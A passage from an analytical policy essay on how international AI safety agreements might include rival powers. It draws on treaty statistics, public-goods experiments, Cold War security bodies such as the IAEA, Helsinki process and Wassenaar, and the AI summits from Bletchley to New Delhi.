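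Bernauer and colleagues reply that if negotiators filtered out everything unpopular, ratifications would not vary as widely as they do. That shows the filtering is incomplete, but it can still bias the estimates. If each treaty in the example gained or lost members for unrelated reasons, the totals would vary a lot and inspections would still look harmless. The team accepts that it has probably underestimated how much targets deter members, and perhaps how much monitoring and enforcement do too. To correct for this, it would have needed to find, for each of the eight features, an outside influence on the treaty's design that had no other effect on membership, which seemed impossible.

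The bias is likely to be worse in security matters, because a government that fears inspectors can block an inspection clause long before ratification. The treaty statistics therefore show that strict terms and wide membership can go together once negotiators have found terms that most states like. They are weak evidence that rivals could reach a strict AI agreement.

### Vetoes and delay

This problem affects decision rules less, because nearly every organisation has one. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) records the original rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. It sorts them into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. Half of the organisations had fewer than ten founders.

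Small groups of founders often kept their vetoes. For organisations outside security and economics and without a major power, the estimated chance of a unanimity rule was about 50% with five founders, 25% with fifteen, and close to zero with more than forty. Security organisations were 48 percentage points more likely to require unanimity than otherwise similar bodies, so the chance with fifteen founders would be about 73%. Development banks and funds mostly weighted their votes, and weighting was somewhat more likely when the founders included a major power. The founders' average level of democracy had no significant effect.

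Past practice suggests that the founders of a small AI safety body concerned with security will want vetoes. Any state the others can't do without is in a good position to insist on one. When bauxite producers set up an association, Australia, the only developed country among the founders, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed so that it would join. Yet Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties with unanimous decisions did not attract significantly more members. Perhaps a veto matters mainly to a few indispensable states, whose membership would hardly change a count of ratifications.

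These records show what founders chose, which may differ from how an organisation works. Payton (2010) notes that almost all international organisations have official voting rules but that many decide by consensus in practice. Blake and Payton think the formal rule still matters in those organisations, because a state that knows it would lose a vote has little reason to hold out. That argument seems sound for majority voting, but it does not apply to an AI body whose formal rule lets members veto decisions.

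More participants do seem to make talks longer. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Rose and Moser studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that negotiations lasted longer when more countries took part. Because they estimated the effects of several factors together, this is better evidence than the comparison of two GATT rounds. The study probably misses talks that collapsed, and those may be the ones in which having many participants did the most harm.

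Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, looked at 168 agreements and included the number of parties among the possible causes of delay. The main finding, however, was that talks on security took longer when an intergovernmental organisation had made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects took less time when one had. A UN draft might therefore be a slow way to begin an AI security agreement, although such organisations may step in mostly where governments are already stuck.

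Founders who want to include a rival and reach agreement quickly could propose an agreement that expires. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on various subjects. Those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. A government would plausibly make a concession more readily if it could withdraw it in five years, and a short term suits a technology that changes quickly. But governments may also prefer short terms for subjects that are easy to negotiate, which would produce the same statistic.

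### Choosing whether to be bound

Experimenters can avoid much of the selection problem because they decide which rules the players face. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had players at the University of Amsterdam play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round every player received 20 points to keep or to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in another. Contributing therefore raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own.

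Before contributing, the players could set up an institution that required its members to contribute all 20 points. Each player said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then voted, and the institution formed only if all of them accepted. Members shared a cost of 2 points, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

The table shows what members and outsiders would earn in a round if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the volunteers went ahead. With no institution and no contributions, everyone would earn 20.

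| Volunteers | Return 0.4: member / outsider | Went ahead | Return 0.65: member / outsider | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15.0 / 36.0 | 3% | 25.0 / 46.0 | 38% |
| Three | 23.3 / 44.0 | 23% | 38.3 / 59.0 | 37% |
| Four | 31.5 / none | 69% | 51.5 / none | 91% |

Three volunteers could always earn more than 20 each by forming an institution without the fourth player. Barrett's reasoning about self-enforcing treaties implies that they should do so and let the fourth free ride, but they mostly refused. Of the institutions that players did form, 83% at the lower return and 68% at the higher return included all four players.

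Kosfeld and colleagues think the main reason for these refusals is fairness: people will not bind themselves if somebody else would gain even more from it. That is plausible, but the same four players met 20 times, so a refusal may also have been a way to push the holdout into joining next time. The unanimity rule probably makes the players look more reluctant than they were. If three volunteers vote independently and go ahead 37% of the time, each votes yes about 72% of the time.

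At the lower return, the option of forming an institution raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return, it raised them from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Groups at the higher return that failed to form an institution contributed only 8.5 points on average, less than groups that never had the option. The failed attempt may have made members less willing to cooperate, though these groups were probably less cooperative to begin with.

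A group of allies deciding whether to accept strict limits on AI while China stays outside is in a similar position to the three volunteers. The models of small clubs assume that such allies will bind themselves, but the experiment suggests that some may refuse, even if going ahead would leave them better off. Something similar happened after the United States left the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, when Australia's environment minister said he did not expect it to succeed without the Americans. However, Blake and Payton's data show that governments often set up small organisations. Outsiders may gain little from most of these, which would give members less to resent.

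The laboratory institution also enforced its rule perfectly, so members could not cheat. In an extra version, they could break the rule but faced an effective punishment, and they behaved much the same once they had learned the game. Nobody can promise a government that a rival AI power will keep to a rule or be punished for breaking it, so the high success rate of the four-player institution is the finding least likely to carry over to AI agreements.

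### Disaster at a known or unknown point

Fear of a common disaster might partly replace enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

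If everyone bought 15 chips, each student finished with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided disaster. In the other two versions, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Sixteen of those twenty groups made disaster certain. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%, and disaster struck all four.

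The value of the last chip explains this. When a group is on course for exactly 150, a student who holds back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and the 5 cents that every chip pays each student. It is worth €2 to the ten students together, so the group would do best to buy 200 chips, but no individual has a reason to pay for them.

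When the threshold was uncertain, pledges became a poor guide to what students would buy. Students pledged slightly more than under the known threshold, an average of 15.8 chips instead of 14.7, but bought an average of 7.7 instead of 15.1. Over 80% bought less than they had pledged. Even with a known threshold, each of the two failures came from a single student who fell far short of a pledge. In an agreement among three or four AI powers, one such defection would be a much larger share of the whole.

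AI looks more like the game with the uncertain threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system, or how careless a developer, has to be before disaster follows. Governments also disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be, but that kind of uncertainty did no harm in the experiment. Negotiators could agree on a red line, but the students' threshold was set by nature, and agreeing on a number would not have moved it. Better measurement could help if it narrowed the range enough. With the payoffs above, a €1 chip becomes worth its price to the buyer once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to it.

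Because they thought the climate threshold could not be determined precisely, they recommended changing countries' incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined. An AI agreement could do the same only if its members controlled something outsiders needed.

### When players also want to win

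In both experiments the players were equals, and nobody gained from another's loss. AI powers are unequal, and governments with security motives may care about staying ahead of others as well as about their own gains. The experiments' payoffs allow a rough check on how much that would change the results.

In the Amsterdam game, three members of an institution would each gain 3.3 points at the lower return, and the outsider would finish 20.7 points ahead of them. A member willing to give up 0.16 of a point to prevent each point of that lead should reject the institution. At the higher return, the threshold is 0.89 of a point. A little rivalry is therefore enough to stop an institution that offers its members modest gains, and the finding that players reject partial institutions probably applies more strongly to states that fear the outsider.

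Cooperation is more stable when the threshold is known. A student who bought nothing while the other nine bought 15 chips each would finish €6 ahead of them but €9.75 poorer than by cooperating. Only someone willing to give up more than €1.60 for each euro of lead would make that choice. A government might value a lead in AI that highly if it thought the lead would decide a war. It would be much more tempted if it could tell itself, as the students with the uncertain threshold could, that its own restraint would hardly change the odds of catastrophe.

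## Case histories of security bodies with rivals inside

Since the 1950s, governments have belonged to the same security bodies as adversaries they were competing hard against. The Helsinki process, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls all reached agreements with rivals among their members. But the Conference on Disarmament has completed no treaty since 1996, and supporters of a landmine ban negotiated theirs outside it.

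| Body or treaty | At the start | Decision rule | Time to agreement | Members now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki process | 35 | Consensus | 25 months | 57 |
| IAEA | 70 signatories | Majority vote on the board | 15 months | About 180 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 | Consensus | 32 months | 42 |
| Conference on Disarmament | 40 | Consensus | Nothing since 1996 | 65 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 122 signatories | Two-thirds vote if consensus failed | 14 months | About 160 |

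The IAEA's time runs from the day Washington sent Moscow a draft, and the mine ban's from Canada's call for a treaty.

### Helsinki: from notice to inspection

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) was open to states with different political systems. Nearly every European state took part, along with the United States and Canada. According to the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the 35 states opened their talks in Helsinki on 3 July 1973 and concluded them there on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, while Western governments wanted promises on human rights and on contact between people in the two blocs. Each side accepted the other's text to get its own, so several dictatorships signed a security agreement that included human rights.

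The military part was small. States would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, normally three weeks ahead, and could invite observers. The measure was voluntary and covered Soviet territory only within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants. The smaller European countries had urged the others to adopt it.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe worked by consensus, so Malta had the same veto as the United States. In July 1975 Malta delayed the conference's conclusion until the other states accepted its wording on the Mediterranean, which included the goal of reducing armed forces there. Koremenos and colleagues would call this a hold-up, though the other states conceded little.

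Relations then worsened. The first review meeting, in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, achieved very little. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in September 1981 it announced a very large exercise near Poland without giving the number of troops. The second meeting, in Madrid, lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. It still produced a mandate for new talks on military confidence, which the governments formally adopted days after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

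Those talks ran in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986. Eleven years after agreeing to voluntary notice, governments now had to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more six weeks ahead, and a state could demand to inspect military activity on another's territory. The host could not refuse, but it had to accept only three inspections a year.

Soviet leaders had long treated military inspection as a cover for spying, and they dropped that objection under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. Given the timing, the concession probably came from the change in leadership and not from the Helsinki talks, which gave Gorbachev a place to make it. The foreword to a National Defense University history instead links the military agreements to growing agreement on human rights, and calls the Helsinki process one of the most successful campaigns of the Cold War.

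In January 1992 the states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed on an exception to consensus. If a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments, the others could act without its consent, though only through political steps outside its territory. Diplomats called this "consensus minus one". In July they used it to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia responded by refusing to let the CSCE's observers stay in Kosovo and two other regions. They left in 1993, so the suspension ended their work in Kosovo, where war broke out in 1998. Yugoslavia returned in 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had fallen. Any one ally of the offender can also block the exception, as Belarus could have done for Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

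The CSCE is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and Russia is still a member. In 2022 Moscow refused to extend the OSCE's large monitoring mission in Ukraine, and in the following years the members could not agree on a regular budget. Groups of members could still send independent experts to report on abuses, because a 1991 procedure lets them do so without consensus. Dodis, the Swiss centre that publishes diplomatic documents, credits the process with helping to prevent or contain major conflicts in Europe until 2022. That seems generous, given the Yugoslav wars and the fighting in Ukraine from 2014.

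### The IAEA: seats for the most advanced

The first American and Soviet attempt to govern nuclear technology together failed. A UN commission argued for six years, mainly over how much access inspectors should have, until the UN dissolved it in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency with the narrower job of spreading peaceful nuclear technology and checking that nobody diverted it to weapons. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) uses the IAEA's archives to reconstruct how governments decided who would run the agency.

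The founders of the International Atomic Energy Agency began with a group of like-minded states but admitted their rival while the statute could still be changed. The Soviet Union was unreceptive at first, so the United States drafted the statute with seven friendly governments. It sent the draft to the Soviet Union on 29 July 1955, and in October the Soviet government accepted it as a basis for negotiation but asked for substantial changes. The two then set up a working group of twelve: the eight original drafters plus the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. Eighty-six states attended the conference that settled the text in the autumn of 1956. The Soviet Union ratified the statute on 8 April 1957, according to United Nations treaty records, and it came into force on 29 July.

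The General Conference includes every member, but a Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The General Conference elected ten of the first board's 23 members. Of the other 13 seats, five went to the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Another five went to the most advanced country in each region that the first five did not represent, and three went to suppliers of nuclear raw material or technical assistance.

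Poorer countries disliked this arrangement from the start. India's delegate warned that a few industrial states would dominate the board and produce a "colonial situation". Egypt wanted proof from countries that claimed to be advanced. Belgium, which produced uranium, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers. At the 1956 conference the twelve defended what they called a delicate balance, and efforts to guarantee Africa and the Middle East a second elected seat failed.

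The board decides most questions by majority, so a rival could be outvoted. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the West and argued unsuccessfully for a board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. In 1970 the General Conference voted 54 to nine, with 13 abstentions, to enlarge the board under a plan that Moscow opposed. In the models considered earlier, a state outvoted in this way may leave, but the Soviet Union stayed. It had a guaranteed seat and probably cared a good deal about keeping nuclear weapons from third countries, especially West Germany.

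That shared interest may explain the rivals' cooperation better than the allocation of board seats does. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to restrain each other. In 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it did not intend the International Atomic Energy Agency to control atomic weapons. Two years later they agreed to create the agency, which would mostly inspect other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive inspections, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

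The board later grew to 35 seats. In 1999 the General Conference approved a further enlargement to 43, but this takes effect only once two-thirds of the members accept it. Mayhew counts 68 of the required 120 acceptances in 2025. Acceptances rose by about one a year between 2017 and 2025, while the agency's growing membership raised the requirement by about 1.3 a year between 2007 and 2025, so at those rates the shortfall grows every year.

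Twelve members cannot stand for election because candidates come from regional groups and these members belong to none. No group has to accept a new member. Kazakhstan spent about thirty years trying to join one and succeeded only in November 2025.

The IAEA's board has continued to make decisions during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022 it adopted a resolution deploring Russia's actions by 26 votes to two, with Russia and China against. Russia remained a member. Since September 2022, IAEA staff have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy.

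### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of like-minded states. From 1949 its members, which eventually numbered 17, agreed on what they would not sell to communist countries. It had no treaty and worked by consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), any member could veto another's export of a controlled item. This use of the veto was unusual, since in most bodies a veto blocks new rules.

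After the Cold War, CoCom's members wanted to replace it with an arrangement that included the countries it had targeted. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, they agreed on 16 November 1993 to end CoCom, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The United States opposed Russian entry to the new arrangement while Russia was selling arms to Iran, and other members refused to start without Russia. In June 1995 Russia promised to make no new arms contracts with Iran, and that September the others let it in. The 33 founders settled the final terms of the replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996. In the more than two years after CoCom closed, each country had applied the old control lists by itself.

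The entry conditions concerned a state's conduct and required working export controls, adherence to the existing non-proliferation regimes, and a responsible policy towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Russia's promise on Iran shows that such conditions can change a state's behaviour before it joins, but they gave the other members little leverage over Russia afterwards. In 2000 Russia announced that it would no longer keep the promise, and it remained a member.

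The new arrangement was much weaker than CoCom. Each government decides for itself what to export. When it refuses a licence for a sensitive item, it tells the others, usually within 30 to 60 days. Another member may then make the same sale as long as it reports the sale. In 1999 the United States proposed banning such sales, but the Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the plan.

The CoCom members agreed to give up their vetoes over one another's exports in November 1993, almost two years before Russia joined the successor agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. These dates don't support blaming the agreement's weakness on Russia's admission. France and Germany, like Russia, also opposed advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions. Without the Soviet threat, the like-minded states no longer wanted strict rules enough to accept American control over their trade. Russia's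 presence mattered more later, when some of them wanted stricter rules again.

Since 2022 Russia has vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, and other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls nationally. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists several from 2024, starting with French rules on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February. In September the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, and eleven countries had already adopted or announced some of these. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* reports that the EU's list of November 2025 also covers items that EU members endorsed but that the export control regimes could not agree on unanimously.

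This workaround let the willing states act without expelling Russia. They could not have expelled it, because the arrangement has no procedure for that and any such decision would need Russia's vote. SIPRI notes that members had discussed the new controls inside the arrangement before adopting them separately, so the stalled body still helped them coordinate. But the separate national lists are less uniform than a common list would be. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that they may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, and sellers can look for the gaps.

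The Wassenaar Arrangement still makes decisions on less contentious items. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participating states, including Russia and the United States, and reports updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes. Non-members also use its control lists. Molnár, the head of its secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* (2026) that it holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries.

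China applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s, but members doubted its record on proliferation, and Beijing gradually lost interest. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that people in China see the arrangement as hostile and humiliating, and that it pushed Beijing towards self-reliance in defence technology. Beijing would surely have wanted its own defence industry anyway, but China now has extensive export controls on critical minerals and has used them against the United States and Japan. No common body constrains both sides. Rivals are not the only danger to the arrangement, since the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings in March 2025.

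### The Conference on Disarmament and the mine ban

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, including all the nuclear powers. Its members completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. India blocked the test ban in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and three against. The test ban treaty has still not come into force, partly because several of the named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

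The conference has negotiated nothing since. Its members need consensus even to adopt each year's programme of work, so any one government can stop talks before they begin. In 2009 they agreed on a programme but could not carry it out. Pakistan objected to negotiating an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, because a freeze would lock in India's larger stocks. Other governments have refused to start on one subject unless the conference also takes up another, such as weapons in space.

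Governments first negotiated limits on landmines in a similar forum. In May 1996 they revised the mine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also works by consensus and now hosts talks on autonomous weapons. The revised rules fell far short of a ban. In October Canada invited every willing government to sign a ban by the end of 1997. The United States tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, whose members got no further than appointing a coordinator.

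The final negotiation of the Mine Ban Treaty took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the main duties applied. When the other states refused, the United States withdrew its proposals. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

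The ban on anti-personnel mines is a good example of a committed core of states keeping to a strict rule. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the trade in them nearly stopped, even among states that had not joined. But the absence of the main military powers has recently weakened the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. They had been willing to give up mines as long as they did not expect to fight a country that had kept them.

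Exclusion may also save less time than the mine ban suggests. The ban took 14 months, while the IAEA statute took only 15 months from the day the United States sent the Soviet Union a draft, though nearly three years from Eisenhower's speech. In both cases, a small group drafted the text before the large conference.

### Détente, parity or design

Rivals reached most of these agreements while their relations were improving. Soviet attitudes to the IAEA changed around the Geneva summit of July 1955, the Final Act came at the height of détente, and the chemical weapons ban and Wassenaar followed the end of the Cold War. The Madrid mandate of 1983 is the main exception, and it was only an agreement to hold more talks. If an AI agreement requires better relations between the United States and China, a membership rule alone will not produce one.

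Military parity is a weaker explanation. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in strategic nuclear weapons by the early 1970s, which gave both sides a reason to prefer predictability. But there was parity during both the failure in Belgrade and the success in Stockholm, so it can't explain why the outcomes differed. Parity may still have been necessary for success. A government that expects to pull far ahead in AI might see little point in talks that it would want if the race were close.

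The Conference on Disarmament operated by consensus both in 1992, when its members finished a demanding treaty, and during the decades of deadlock that followed. So consensus does not prevent agreement when the main powers want one. The decision rule makes more difference after relations break down. Since 2022 the IAEA board has outvoted Russia, while Russia has been able to block decisions in the OSCE and Wassenaar, which require consensus. This comparison is imperfect, because the IAEA's decisions require little of Russia. Russia might have left a body that could order inspections of its weapons by majority vote.

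Like the treaty statistics, case histories underrepresent bodies that governments never founded, because historians write less about them. Four or five histories can suggest how a design works under strain, but they can't show how likely a new inclusive body is to succeed.

### Troops, plutonium and software

OpenAI, among others, has proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most capable AI. The comparison fits some parts of the IAEA better than others.

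The governments at Helsinki commanded the troops whose movements they announced, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. But private utilities also run many of the reactors that the IAEA inspects, and private exporters apply for the licences that Wassenaar members issue. In both cases, governments first made domestic laws that bind the companies. An AI agreement would need similar laws, which the United States still lacks for incident reporting.

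The pace of AI development is harder to deal with. CSIS estimates that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and developers replace their leading models several times in that period. The Helsinki threshold of 25,000 troops lasted eleven years because the size of an army unit didn't change much. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model would become outdated sooner, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Governments could let technical staff update the limits without a new negotiation, but a state will not easily give up its say over what counts as dangerous if it fears its rivals.

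An AI body that chose its board the way the IAEA does would run into the same difficulty. Each year the outgoing IAEA board names the most advanced nuclear states. In 1957 the top five were fairly obvious, but in the 1990s a group of experts who broadly agreed on the criteria could not agree on how to weight them. An AI board would certainly include the United States and China, but governments would fight over the third, fourth and fifth places, and the right answer might change within a year. Annual selection allows for such changes, but by 1969 an American delegate was describing 11 of the IAEA board's seats as permanent in practice.

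Software is also very hard to count. IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a country has received and produced with what they find on site, and a shortfall means that some may have gone elsewhere. Copying an AI model leaves no shortfall, because the original is still there. Inspectors could count the specialised chips that run it, which governments already license for export, but they couldn't tell from the count how the chips are being used.

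The Helsinki notice of exercises looks the easiest measure in these histories to adapt, because it required only a warning before a particular kind of event, not a count of a country's whole army. AI powers could similarly warn each other of a serious incident or a very large training run. These warnings would be more difficult to check, however. An exercise of 25,000 troops is hard to hide from satellites, so a false or missing notice carried some risk of exposure. A rival might notice a new data centre from its buildings and power supply, but it could not see from outside which model the computers were training.

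The mine ban is a poor model for a ban on the most capable AI. Many ordinary armies had mines, so 122 states could remove a large part of the problem without the great powers, and most of those states could defend themselves in other ways. An AI ban without the United States and China would cover far less. Its members could still refuse to buy certain systems or allow them on their territory, which would matter to companies that sell abroad.

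## The record of AI summits and treaty talks

Since 2023, governments have held four large summits on civilian AI and three on military AI. Negotiators in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a treaty on AI. The participants and the commitments they made varied. Readers can compare them using the official texts and lists of signatories, but can't tell from these documents whether any government or company later behaved differently.

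### Bletchley: one text with China, one without

Britain hosted the first summit, on the safety of the most capable AI systems, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governing Conservatives quarrelled over whether to invite China. That September, during a row about alleged Chinese spying in Parliament, Foreign Secretary James Cleverly confirmed the invitation. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* reported his argument that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field.

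Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted China kept out of the summit because it was not part of the "free world", and The Independent reported his complaint that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". The former prime minister Liz Truss made a more practical objection in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, saying that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reported his answer that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

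All 28 countries at the AI Safety Summit, including China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), as did the EU. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ.

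The declaration contained almost nothing that a government could break, so Truss's objection turned out not to matter much and China gave up very little by signing. Sunak was right when he said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the people who thought Britain would never get an agreement with China had been wrong, but this agreement required almost nothing of anyone.

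On the second day he announced a more concrete one, under which "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China.

It is unclear whether Britain left China out of the testing agreement or China declined to join. Reuters reported at the time that Chinese representatives were not included in the second day of talks. A later report, *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), said that they attended a leaders' meeting that day but that China did not back the agreement. The Chinese technology ministry would not explain why. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions because they were for like-minded countries. A Chinese refusal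 would be evidence that a wider group would have had to accept a weaker agreement, but if Britain never offered China the agreement, we cannot tell what China would have accepted.

### Seoul: three texts in two days

At the next summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU adopted a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science on 21 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement the next day, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

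The leaders' group at Seoul was the same group that had backed the testing agreement at Bletchley. In the annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirmed the importance of coordinating their research. The declaration also supported networks between national AI safety institutes and noted separate pledges by companies.

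The ministers committed to identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. This goal is more demanding than anything in the Bletchley declaration, because a government that accepts a threshold has to act when a model reaches it. The ministers had not yet agreed on any thresholds, but they planned to work on them in time for the next summit, in Paris.

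China did not sign the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). South Korean officials had said that China would skip the leaders' online session but send a representative to the ministers' meeting. The signatories listed in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications are the Bletchley countries without Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Ireland's absence is unlikely to have been a protest, since it shared the values of most of the signatories and the EU signed, so a missing name alone is weak evidence of disagreement.

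The wider Seoul group therefore had a more specific safety goal than the leaders did, even though it included India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Because the group didn't include China, its text doesn't show whether the main rivals would have agreed to thresholds together.

### Paris: the allies who refused

France and India chaired the third summit, in February 2025, and broadened the subject to include jobs, energy, market concentration and access to AI in poorer countries. A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* counts 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups in the working group.

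The official copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They supported "Trust and Safety" in general terms but left out the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

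Little of the statement was negotiated at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all its delegations approved the statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, and classes it as a non-binding instrument.

Washington gave no formal reason for refusing. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). DW quoted him as saying that partnering with authoritarian technology suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentioned reports that the United States had questioned the statement's wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

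Britain complained that the statement was too weak. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had refused to sign for apparently contrary reasons. A vague text may therefore lose both states that find it too weak and states that find it too strong, although critics doubted Britain's explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

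Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all signed the Bletchley declaration, are also missing from the official list. Their absence attracted much less attention, and they may simply not have got round to signing. The Paris statement had twice as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but it lost six of the original 28, including the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

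### New Delhi: ninety countries and no mention of safety

The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran also endorsed it. The Indian government delayed publication by a day to get as many signatories as possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

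The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi Declaration kept rising. On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. A later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the number of countries to 90.

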